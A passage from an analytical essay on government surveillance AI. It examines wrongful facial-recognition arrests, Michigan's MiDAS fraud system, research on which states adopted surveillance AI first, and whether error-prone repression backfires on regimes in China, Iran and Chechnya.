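Several things made the task easier than Britain's database search. The camera was close to the people it scanned, and the alert list contained only people the police wanted to find. The force says it set a conservative threshold. With about three alerts per deployment, officers had time to check each one and could settle most doubts by asking the person's name. The force doesn't say how many people on the list walked past undetected, or what happened to the nine people wrongly flagged.

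These figures also come from the police themselves. London's Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in Croydon, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the force hadn't released its full evaluation. Accurate matching doesn't settle every objection. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports a warning from the state's privacy watchdog.

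Errors in live facial recognition tend to come to light quickly. When cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, and he brought a legal case. Someone whose photograph appears in a list of possible burglars after a retrospective search may never hear about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that British regulators found police followed data-protection rules better in live use than in retrospective searches, perhaps partly because people are more likely to learn of live errors.

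### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota. According to charging documents described in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, police used facial recognition to identify the woman in the surveillance video as Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee. A detective then compared the video with her driving licence and social media photographs and decided that her face, build and hair matched, according to the local broadcaster WDAY.

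That comparison probably added little evidence. Software that searches millions of faces returns the ones that look most like the suspect, so an innocent person on the list will often resemble the suspect to a detective too. An independent check, such as where Lipps had been on the days of the thefts, would have given the police much better evidence, but nobody from Fargo called to ask her.

US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), she spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive from a state she says she had never visited, before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer there obtained bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and she was released on Christmas Eve. The records had existed since before her arrest, and any officer could have asked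 for them. The police admitted their mistakes in March 2026 but didn't apologise. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) reports that Lipps sued the city and the detective for that amount in September.

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he hadn't committed after face recognition software picked him out, and he needed two years to clear his name. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people, and the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists more. Neither count can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody publishes how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow. The lists also include only people who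 learned that software had identified them, so someone who pleaded guilty to avoid a long wait in jail might never appear on one.

Detroit has the clearest record of what happens when an error becomes expensive. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, based on a false facial recognition match, and held him for about 30 hours. A few months later, then police chief James Craig said that the software used alone would name the wrong person about 96% of the time. The department kept using it, and in February 2023 it arrested Porcha Woodruff on another false match while Williams's lawsuit was pending. In June 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed to strict rules on what officers must do before an arrest.

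BridgeDetroit reports that the department then used facial recognition only nine times in 2025, down 91% from 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The settlement probably caused much of the drop, more by adding a rule that makes every search more work than by costing a big city $300,000. It is unknown whether Detroit now misses more violent criminals, and the department says it has no data on how often its searches led to an arrest or conviction.

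### Immigration agents

American immigration agents have looser rules. Since 2025 they have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets them photograph someone's face and search government records for the person's name and immigration status. 404 Media, which revealed the app, reported that it could search about 200 million images. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago said agents had used it more than 100,000 times.

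That same month, 404 Media reported on an agent's testimony about a woman detained in Oregon. The agent had scanned her twice, and the app had returned two different names, both wrong. An agent who gets two different names can see that something is wrong, but one who scans once and gets a wrong name has no such warning.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told the committee that they treat a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an agent may ignore a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security defends the app as lawful. If Thompson's account is right, the agency lets its agents disregard the kind of evidence that freed Lipps. A birth certificate can be forged or borrowed, but an agent who gives it no weight can't use it to correct a false match.

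The app has no published error rate. If it returned a wrong name in only 1% of 100,000 scans, it would have misidentified 1,000 people. People in immigration detention have no right to a government-funded lawyer, many can't vote, and some could be deported before a court hears from them. Misidentified citizens have more recourse if they can convince someone that they are citizens.

### Michigan's fraud findings

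Welfare agencies can punish people too. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in benefit claims. It flagged discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It created some of these discrepancies itself, because it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, including weeks when the person had no job. It then sent a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated people who didn't reply as guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

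The agency later reviewed its findings from the first two years:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

About 44,000 findings were wrong in total. An earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings had put the error rate at 93%. Human involvement seems to have greatly reduced errors, though the automatic findings and those that involved a person may have come from different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the findings that involved a person were still wrong.

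Like much of the platform in Xinjiang, MiDAS ran on simple rules, so it is weak evidence about machine learning, but it is much better evidence about incentives. The penalties went into state funds that helped to pay for the agency, so a false positive brought in money unless the victim contested it. In the decision rule, $C_{FP}$ was then negative, and the agency gained from flagging innocent people who did not object. There is no good evidence that officials intended this. But they had little financial reason to look for the mistake, and lawyers for the claimants noticed it before the agency acted.

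The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015. It refunded about $21 million. After Michigan's Supreme Court let claimants seek damages, the state agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million. By then, some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### The form of government or the power of the people flagged

All of these institutions answer to elected governments, yet their errors had very different careers:

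| Case | Who found the error | Time to correct it | Known cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Britain's database search | A government-commissioned laboratory | Over a year after police chiefs knew, the software was still in use | New software; a month with fewer leads |
| Angela Lipps | Her lawyer | Over five months in jail | A $10 million lawsuit |
| Robert Williams | Williams and the detectives, when they compared the photographs | About 30 hours in custody; over four years to a settlement | $300,000 and strict rules |
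| Woman in Oregon | An agent's second scan gave another name | Unknown | None known |
| Nine false alerts in Western Australia | Police | Not published, probably minutes | Officers' time |
| MiDAS | Claimants and their lawyers | Two years to stop, nine to a settlement | About $41 million |

All these agencies work in democracies, so the form of government can't explain the differences between them. The power of the people flagged explains some of the differences. Agencies did the least checking before acting against benefit claimants and immigrants. Lipps was an American citizen but couldn't vote in Fargo, so the police there could do her great harm without losing a voter's support. In Britain, the investigators who wanted more leads could complain to the police chiefs, while the people in the database who benefited from the higher threshold didn't know that it had been raised and then lowered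 again.

Power is hard to separate from other causes, though. British software makes more mistakes about Black women than about white men, so Black women could suffer more false matches even if officers treated everyone alike. The National Physical Laboratory calculates that the choice of whom to search for can affect which groups end up on candidate lists more than the software's bias does. A proper test would compare how the same agency treats equally doubtful flags against a judge and a benefit claimant, but no agency has published such a comparison.

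Democratic institutions do help expose and remedy errors after they occur. They published a laboratory report, carried out a critical inspection, brought about the Detroit settlement and let Michigan's claimants recover some of their money. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that one British force suspended its live cameras after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people. The British government now plans new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. The leaked bulletins from Xinjiang contain no comparable responses to error.

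So the number of errors an agency will accept at first seems to depend more on the power of the people it flags than on the form of government. The form of government seems to be the better guide to whether the agency ever has to stop, but that matters less for early adoption. British police have been able to search their national database by face since 2014. Wilding and Boffey report that when the Home Office updated the software in 2021, tests found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches. For about seven years, police in a democracy had used a version that missed most of the people the new one could find.

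## Who adopted surveillance AI first

British police adopted weak face-search software early, as the argument predicts a secret police force would, but one country is not enough to tell whether repressive states generally adopted surveillance AI earlier than democracies. Researchers have since compared many countries, and many police forces within China, mostly by recording which governments bought or used it.

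### Counting countries

The best-known count is *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It found government use of AI surveillance in 75 of the 176 countries examined, including 51% of advanced democracies, 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the countries in between.

One full-time researcher and some volunteers compiled this index from news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources. For each country they recorded whether the government used facial recognition, smart policing (such as crime prediction) or a smart-city platform, which links cameras and other sensors across a city. They sorted countries by the average of three democracy ratings, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*. They didn't measure how much surveillance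 each government did, so the showcase system that the Chinese company Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes in 2017 would be enough to count France as a user, just as China counts as one with its far more extensive surveillance in Xinjiang.

The index also can't show which governments adopted the technology first. Most of its sources date from 2017 to 2019, and it counts a government that had used the technology for years the same as one that had just started.

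Some of the answers are probably wrong, too. Governments hide surveillance, and a free press makes it easier to find, so the researchers are more likely to have missed it in autocracies. They left out Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, among others, because the evidence was only circumstantial. They may also have counted surveillance that didn't exist, because companies and officials exaggerate. A Thai technology expert told Feldstein that a much-advertised smart city in Phuket had turned out to be free wifi for tourists.

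Wealth is a bigger problem for the comparison. Suppose that 60% of rich countries and 20% of poor ones use AI surveillance, regardless of their form of government. If 80% of democracies but only 40% of autocracies are rich, then 52% of democracies and 36% of autocracies will use it. These invented figures almost reproduce the gap in the index, even though they assume that both kinds of government want the technology equally. Autocracies could even be more eager to use it at each level of income and still have a lower overall share. If 70% of rich autocracies and 25% of poor ones used it, the share for all autocracies would be 43%.

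Resources seem to affect which countries adopt AI surveillance. Fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa used it, which Feldstein attributes mainly to technological underdevelopment. Forty of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets used it, and Feldstein considers military spending a better predictor than the form of government. But a large military budget can reflect a rich economy, a serious threat or both, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of wealth.

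Feldstein updated the index in 2022 in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, which counts 97 countries with AI surveillance tools, 52 of them democracies. About half of the world's countries were democracies at the time, so democracies were only slightly more likely than autocracies to have the technology. Some of the increase from the earlier count of 75 countries may come from a wider definition, since the later count includes software that monitors social media.

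These counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that autocracies adopted surveillance AI early while democracies waited for better software. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that a repressive state adopts sooner than a democracy with the same money and engineers.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

Comparing places within one country avoids many of these problems. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition after political unrest, and whether it helps them prevent further unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports published between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies.

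Their main estimates compare each prefecture, a large administrative district, with itself over time, and each company with itself before and after its first contract:

| Change | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more unrest | Police purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter | Up 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.35 to 0.38 using weather |
| One standard deviation more unrest | Police purchases of surveillance cameras in the next quarter | Up 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations, or 0.56 to 0.60 using weather |
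| One standard deviation more facial recognition already bought | Extra unrest in weather that favours it | Down by about a quarter |
| One standard deviation more facial recognition and cameras together | Extra unrest in weather that favours it | Down by more than half |
| A company's first police contract after unrest | Software products within two years | About 10 more, or 48.6% |

One standard deviation, a common measure of how much something varies, was about 18 events per prefecture per quarter for unrest and about 3.5 contracts for police purchases. So by the first estimate, 18 extra events led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

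Unrest and purchases could rise together for some other reason, such as a booming city having more protests and more money for equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that the weather could explain. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain can change the chance of a protest in a particular city. The police don't control the weather, so if they buy more after weather-driven unrest, the unrest is probably the cause.

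An algorithm picked the most useful predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations. Bad weather could also affect purchases by damaging the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue made little difference. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The method divides the data at random. When Beraja and colleagues tried 100 different divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the estimate without weather.

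Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less of it wouldn't show whether the purchases worked. Researchers instead checked how strongly weather affected unrest in each place. Weather that normally encourages unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, and neither did cameras without facial recognition. So good city management and fear of visible cameras probably don't explain the effect on their own.

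This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the software helped the police. Beraja and colleagues couldn't randomise which police forces bought it, and the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only two of their four versions of the analysis. Still, the fake bomb detectors could hardly have produced this pattern. Police who bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of those they hired had desk jobs. If false leads had overwhelmed them, they would probably have needed more officers on the street, unless they ignored most of the alerts.

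The link between unrest and purchases fits the decision rule. A protest makes missing an organiser seem worse, which lowers the precision that the police require. But a frightened police force would also pay more for an accurate system, so a rise in contracts is consistent with both explanations. The study also covers no democracies, so it can't show that Chinese police bought earlier than police elsewhere would have in the same situation.

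### From police contracts to better products

Purchases by repressive police forces can change what everyone else can buy. A police contract pays a company and often gives it access to government data, such as video from street cameras, to train its software. A 2018 contract with a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province required a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

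Beraja and colleagues looked at companies whose first government contract came from public security bodies in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Before the contract, these companies weren't producing more software than expected. Two years after it, they had produced about ten more products, around five of them for commercial customers. They also produced more software than companies that had won contracts from other public bodies in equally restless places. The difference was about ten products in the simplest comparison, but it fell to four after controlling for the size of the company and the contract, and a difference of four could be due to chance.

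Companies with these police contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, an increase of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The tripling is a rough estimate because few Chinese facial recognition companies export, and Beraja and colleagues found only 176 export deals. The estimate also gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries.

If this feedback is strong, the first buyers shorten their own head start, because their money and data make cautious users willing to buy sooner. It is unknown whether this happens, because the study counts new software and major upgrades, which may not be more accurate.

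The software that Chinese police bought may have been good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition algorithms from around the world, and Chinese companies held the top four places for accuracy in a ranking that Beraja and colleagues cite. The ranking doesn't show which algorithms the police used or how well they worked on blurred street video. But the industry that sold to an error-tolerant state included the most accurate companies in the test, so error tolerance may not be needed to explain why Chinese police bought so much.

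### Who buys from abroad

The same economists also studied international trade. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, starting from the sources behind the Carnegie index and adding deals from company websites and news reports. The April 2025 version of the paper gives these averages for the 100 largest economies:

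| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All surveillance AI | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies signed more than twice as many deals. Beraja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weak democracies and autocracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but they mean relative to these countries' imports of other advanced technology, such as robots and drones. After allowing for distance and the size of each economy, a weak democracy or autocracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a strong democracy to import another advanced technology from any given country. For surveillance AI, it was only about 0.5 points less likely. The smaller gap suggests that these governments have a particular interest in surveillance, but it does not show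 that they bought the technology first.

The abstract of the paper's 2023 version claimed only that weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. The 2025 version lists among its main findings that they are relatively more likely to import it at all. Both versions agree on the role of unrest. In weak democracies and autocracies, one standard deviation more unrest raised the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in imports of Chinese weapons, but not in imports of American surveillance AI or in strong democracies.

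The data are annual, so a deal in the same year as a protest could have come first. But Chinese surveillance deals weren't more common in the two years before unrest, which makes it less likely that governments bought the technology because they expected unrest.

Beraja and colleagues also find that elections became less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. They don't claim that the technology caused the decline, and think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's wider attempt to tighten control. Only 1 of 21 autocracies and weak democracies with many such purchases later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with few. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, there would be about an 11% chance of the first group having one or none.

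Others disagree about the role of regime type. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan find from three sets of trade data that China exports AI to democracies and autocracies alike, while the form of government does influence American exports. This may conflict less than it seems with Beraja and colleagues' data, in which China's deals are also split almost evenly between strong democracies and other countries. Beraja and colleagues see a bias toward autocracies because they compare these deals with China's exports of other technology, which show no such bias. *Exporting the Surveillance State* also finds some decline in elections among autocracies and weak democracies that bought American systems during unrest, though the estimate is less precise. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* reports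 that importers of American AI became more autocratic, and finds no general link between Chinese exports and democratic decline.

Import records don't include what a country buys from its own companies, so they omit the 28,023 contracts in *AI-tocracy*. Those contracts probably reflect one of the largest early adoptions of surveillance AI.

### What purchase records leave out

All of these studies measure purchases or use, not how accurate a system was when a government bought it, so none directly tests whether repressive states accept worse systems than democracies do. Beraja and colleagues know the price in only about 5% of the export deals and have no information about other features of the products. Suppose that a dictatorship and a democracy both bought facial recognition software in 2018, and that the dictatorship's wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100 while the democracy's wrongly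 flagged one in 100,000. The two purchases would look the same in the trade data.

The accuracy figures Feldstein collected in 2019 come from democracies. An independent report found that the facial recognition used by London's Metropolitan Police had an error rate of 81%. If that is the share of matches that were wrong, precision was 19%. Around the same time, Axon, a leading American supplier of police body cameras, decided not to offer facial recognition on them because its ethics board called the technology too unreliable to justify its use.

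Poor results after a purchase are weaker evidence that the buyer knowingly tolerated errors. Feldstein reports that Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. Crime rates also depend on much besides camera accuracy. People Feldstein spoke to in the Philippines described Chinese surveillance technology there as largely "security theater". These governments may have accepted the errors knowingly, or they may have believed the sales pitch.

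A proper test would need the date of each purchase, the software version and its error rates at the time. NIST's results could supply some of this data. Researchers could match each contract to the latest test of that company's software and compare buyers with similar budgets in the same year. If the argument is right, the software repressive states first bought should have higher false-positive rates than the software other buyers first bought. The match would be imperfect, because a company may send NIST a better algorithm than the one it sells, and street cameras produce worse pictures than those used in laboratory tests.

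An easier test would use China's contracts, some of which list the losing bids as well as the winner. Researchers could check how often the police turned down a more accurate system at the same price. They could also compare the police with Chinese banks, hospitals and schools that bought from the same industry. If these buyers consistently chose companies with more accurate software than the police did, differences between countries couldn't explain it. But these buyers may need the software for simpler tasks, such as checking one person's face against one photograph, so researchers would have to compare purchases made for the same task.

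Even this would miss how buyers used the software, since two police forces can set very different alert thresholds on the same system. Researchers would need the threshold, the number of alerts and a sample of checked cases. *From Democracies to Autocracies* examines how six systems in six countries were tested, including Xinjiang's IJOP, Lavender and Britain's camera vans. But the systems were chosen partly because public documents about them existed, so they aren't evidence of what is typical.

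### Other reasons to buy early

Without such data, something other than error tolerance may explain the purchases. The simplest alternative is that repressive governments want more control over their populations and buy whatever helps. This fits the rise in purchases after unrest about as well as error tolerance does, and it doesn't require the software to be unreliable. The two explanations predict different choices only when an unreliable system is available and a reliable one isn't. A ruler who wants control but cares about false positives would then wait, while an error-tolerant one would buy.

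Repressive states could adopt surveillance AI early because their access to data makes it more accurate, rather than because they tolerate errors. If the police give companies images of millions of faces, local software may become accurate sooner than software in countries that keep such data private. The growth in software after police contracts and the success of Chinese companies in NIST's ranking both support this explanation, but researchers haven't shown that police data caused the companies' success.

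State money also matters, at least for poor countries. Feldstein notes that Chinese companies often offer soft loans with their products, and that countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda might not otherwise get the technology. Mauritius received long-term Chinese financing on the condition that it hire Chinese firms. A subsidy can lead a buyer to purchase earlier without making it more tolerant of errors. But state money doesn't seem to explain the wider pattern. Beraja and colleagues find that countries receiving more Chinese aid weren't more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and that within China, unrest still led to purchases after controlling for local government revenue.

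Weak privacy law is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from error tolerance, because a person who can't sue over surveillance usually can't sue over a false match either. But the two explanations should lead to different outcomes as the software improves. A police force that is holding back because of false positives should adopt the software once they become rare enough. A ban such as the one in Portland, Oregon, which Feldstein describes as a complete prohibition of facial recognition, stays in force however accurate the software becomes, and a system that never misidentifies anyone is a greater threat to privacy than one that often does. Error tolerance would gain support as an explanation if democracies that held back in 2019 began buying as error rates fell, while privacy law would be the better explanation if they kept their bans.

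## When errors hurt the regime that makes them

A repressive state has a selfish reason to worry about wrongful flags, because they can turn harmless people into opponents. This risk is part of what Anastasopoulos and Lian call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If a regime sets a low threshold for flagging people, false alarms overwhelm its police, and the innocent people they pick up grow angry. If it sets a high threshold, it misses real opponents, and the ruler may take the lack of alarms as a sign that all is well.

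Every user of a predictive system faces some version of this choice, and a state that didn't care about innocent people could simply pick the low threshold. The dilemma constrains such a state only if wrongful flags come back to hurt it. Suppose that punishing a real opponent removes one opponent, while punishing an innocent person creates $b$ new ones on average, among the victim's family and friends. If a share $p$ of the people punished are real opponents, each punishment changes the number of opponents by

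$$(1-p)\,b - p$$

Repression then shrinks the opposition only if $p > b/(1+b)$, which is the earlier decision rule with $b$ in place of the cost ratio. So backlash can give even a callous ruler a reason to want precision. The crudest system in the worked example flagged 990 targets and 99,990 innocents. Acting on every flag would enlarge the opposition if wrongful punishment created more than one new opponent for every 101 innocent victims. The regime might accept that, since a victim's angry cousin is usually less dangerous than an experienced organiser. If wrongful punishment scares more people out of politics than it draws in, $b$ is negative and the constraint disappears.

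Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that regimes swing between the two thresholds, which they call "threshold whiplash". Chinese local officials target too many people because their superiors judge them on preventing protests. When the public reacts, Beijing steps in and loosens the rules. A government might have reason to swing this way, because a sensitive anniversary makes misses seem worse and a wave of protests makes false positives seem worse.

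The main cases cited are China's pandemic health codes and Iran's hijab cameras. Both systems made mistakes. To tell whether those mistakes caused the harm to each regime, we can ask whether a perfectly accurate system would have avoided it.

### China's health codes

Chinese health apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and people with a red code could be confined to their homes. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a Chinese news report from March 2020 about people who had to quarantine because of errors in a phone company's location data.

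It is much less clear that better data would have prevented the protests of November 2022, when people in several cities, after nearly three years of living with the codes, held up blank sheets of paper. The protests followed an apartment fire in Ürümqi that killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims. Lockdowns confined whole buildings and districts, including people who had tested negative. Knowing exactly who was infected might have made these lockdowns unnecessary, but no phone app could have provided that information.

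On 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions, while police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as their clearest example of whiplash. But the government abandoned a policy rather than adjusting a threshold, and it tightened political policing while loosening health rules. The episode is good evidence that public anger can defeat a policy, but only weak evidence that false positives caused the anger.

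The Henan bank depositors' red codes were deliberate, not a software error. In June 2022, they were given to 1,317 customers of four rural banks that had stopped paying out savings. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, only 446 of these customers were in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and the rest were outside the province. Two epidemic-control officials decided to assign the red codes and ordered three others to do it. The codes may also have affected people the officials weren't targeting, since one depositor said the codes of four relatives registered in her household had turned red too.

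This abuse made national headlines, the codes turned green again, and the city's disciplinary authorities punished all five officials, removing one from his post. So even in China, those responsible for a wrongful flag sometimes face consequences. But the Party handled the punishment internally, and the following month Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing in depositors' apps.

### Iran's hijab cameras

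Some of the Iranian cameras' mistakes were comic. Sinaiee's *Iran's Police Sends ‘Hijab Warning’ Text Messages To Men* reports that Mohammad-Ali Abtahi, a cleric and former vice-president, said he had received a hijab warning while alone in his car. He joked that the cameras must have caught him without his turban. The BBC's *‘Your car will be confiscated’: Iran women defy hijab law despite threats* describes a similar case involving a man with long hair, but adds that police also seem to have sent general reminders to men indiscriminately. But mistakes also caused resentment. Iran Times' *Motorists irate as they get ticketed for hejab violation* (2020) found that the angriest motorists were those who said the morality police had summoned them in error and who had spent hours clearing their names.

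Iran's bigger difficulty, however, was the number of women it flagged correctly. Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic of rare events doesn't apply, because unveiled women are common. If a fifth of women drivers are unveiled, and a camera catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, then 96% of the women it flags are unveiled.

Iranian authorities said that in three months of 2023 they had sent a million warning texts, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred over 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. Blout cites these figures in *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women* and writes that women were nevertheless going unveiled in unprecedented numbers three years after the 2022 protests. The authorities hesitated to arrest them en masse for fear of another uprising, and relied more on texts and fines. "There are just too many of them," one journalist told Blout. (Confiscations later became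 far more common, and Amnesty International's *Iran* puts them in the hundreds of thousands.) Even perfect cameras would only have identified more women whom the police were afraid to arrest. The dress code itself damaged the regime because very many women rejected it, and a correct flag could provoke them as much as a false one.

The uprising of January 2026 grew out of protests that shopkeepers had begun in late December over the collapse of Iran's currency, and it spread to all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the cameras failed to prevent it, and that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people. This is strong evidence that surveillance had not replaced soldiers. We can learn little from it about false positives, because the hijab cameras were looking for uncovered hair and there is no sign that mistaken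 warnings led people to protest.

### Does indiscriminate repression backfire?

Research on civil wars gives a better idea of $b$, because armies at war have often punished people almost at random. The usual view is that this backfires. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) cites a review by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas that lists at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which it provoked more insurgent violence. Some victims' relatives join the rebels for revenge. Other people join because staying neutral no longer keeps them safe, while the rebels can offer at least some protection. Deterrence theory also predicts that random punishment makes staying neutral less safe.

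Lyall doubts much of this evidence. Researchers often interview people who became rebels after an attack, but they can't easily find those whom the attack frightened into staying at home. They also struggle to tell whether the army's violence caused the rebels' violence or the other way round.

To get around these problems, Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Most of the shells came from a base whose doctrine was to fire at random times, to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. Much of the rest came from a base where soldiers fired by accident or while drunk. Random fire makes the comparison more like an experiment, since the army wasn't choosing villages for their recent rebel activity. Lyall matched similar places from a sample of 73 that were shelled and 74 that weren't, then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days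 before and after each strike. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others.

That result is surprising, given that the strikes killed at least 265 people. But it covers only three months, and angry villagers may wait longer or fight elsewhere. In *Random or Retributive?*, Siroky accepts that random violence reduced attacks in the same places in the short term, but argues that this doesn't make it effective overall.

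Whether repression backfires may also depend on the amount of violence. *Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (Zhukov, 2022) uses records of 35,130 acts of government violence and 9,451 acts of rebel violence in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012. After a month with no government operations, a typical district could expect less than one rebel attack. After a month with 100 operations it could expect 18, but after a month with 250 it could again expect less than one. A similar rise and fall appears in 60% to 94% of the conflicts in a wider set of 71 countries, depending on the dataset.

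Zhukov's explanation is that beyond some point the rebels lose people faster than they can recruit, even if the government is also killing many civilians. "Violence is a substitute for information," Zhukov writes. If one side hits an enemy supporter with three bullets in four and the other with one in four, the less accurate side has to fire three times as many bullets to do the same damage. The reasoning is similar in Gregory and colleagues' model of Stalin, where a dictator with poor information kills more people.

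The location of the turning point is very uncertain. The average district saw 17 government operations a month, so the estimates for 250 operations are based on few cases. An alternative version of Zhukov's analysis puts the turning point at 187 operations and predicts 297 rebel attacks just below it, although no district recorded more than 64 attacks in a month. If the general pattern is right, most governments are in the range where more violence makes more enemies, and false positives hurt them. A government willing to use extreme violence could avoid that harm.

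Even very violent governments seem to use better information when they have it. Gohdes (2014) studied killings by the Syrian government and whether they targeted particular people. Where the internet was fully accessible, about a quarter of the killings were targeted, compared with less than a tenth where there was no internet. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that online surveillance helps a state find specific opponents, so when it shuts down the internet it loses that information and kills less selectively. But the Syrian government tended to cut access where it was fighting the opposition, and much of the killing there would probably have been untargeted anyway.

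All of this concerns armed conflict. A brief detention would presumably anger and frighten people less than an artillery shell. The best evidence on states at peace comes from *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020), whose theory contradicts the claim that repressive states readily act on bad information. Xu argues that stable dictatorships avoid large-scale indiscriminate repression because it harms the economy, invites sanctions, provokes the public and can split the elite. A dictator who can't tell radical opponents from moderate ones therefore spends on public services to keep the moderates quiet. Arresting the radicals becomes the better option only when his information improves.

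Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police surveillance project that reached different counties at different times. Counties that completed its first phase early raised their spending on public security by about 4 to 12% relative to the others. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the Golden Shield. In a later phase, counties that piloted new camera systems had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. The difference had vanished by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that the remaining ones may have learned to hide.

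If local police had been willing to arrest people on weak evidence, they wouldn't have needed better surveillance to arrest more of them. This counts against the argument about early adoption, at least for ordinary political policing. The results also hold when Xu leaves out Xinjiang. But Xu can't tell from the data how many of the new prisoners were opponents, and the cameras may simply have given the police more suspects, whether or not they were opponents.

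Repression can provoke a backlash even when a government correctly identifies the people it wants to target. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes research on prominent online critics imprisoned by Saudi Arabia. After their release, the critics wrote less against the government, but their followers became more hostile to it.

### Can a flawed system work through fear?

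People may obey a surveillance system that works badly if they believe it works well. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching.

A small amount of fear is easy to produce. Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026) reports an experiment in Kazakhstan in which some of 5,025 survey participants were reminded that the government might be able to see what they did online. The reminder made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer politically sensitive questions. The drop was 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 0.9 among the others. The reminder needed no working surveillance system behind it. However, skipping a survey question is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a protest.

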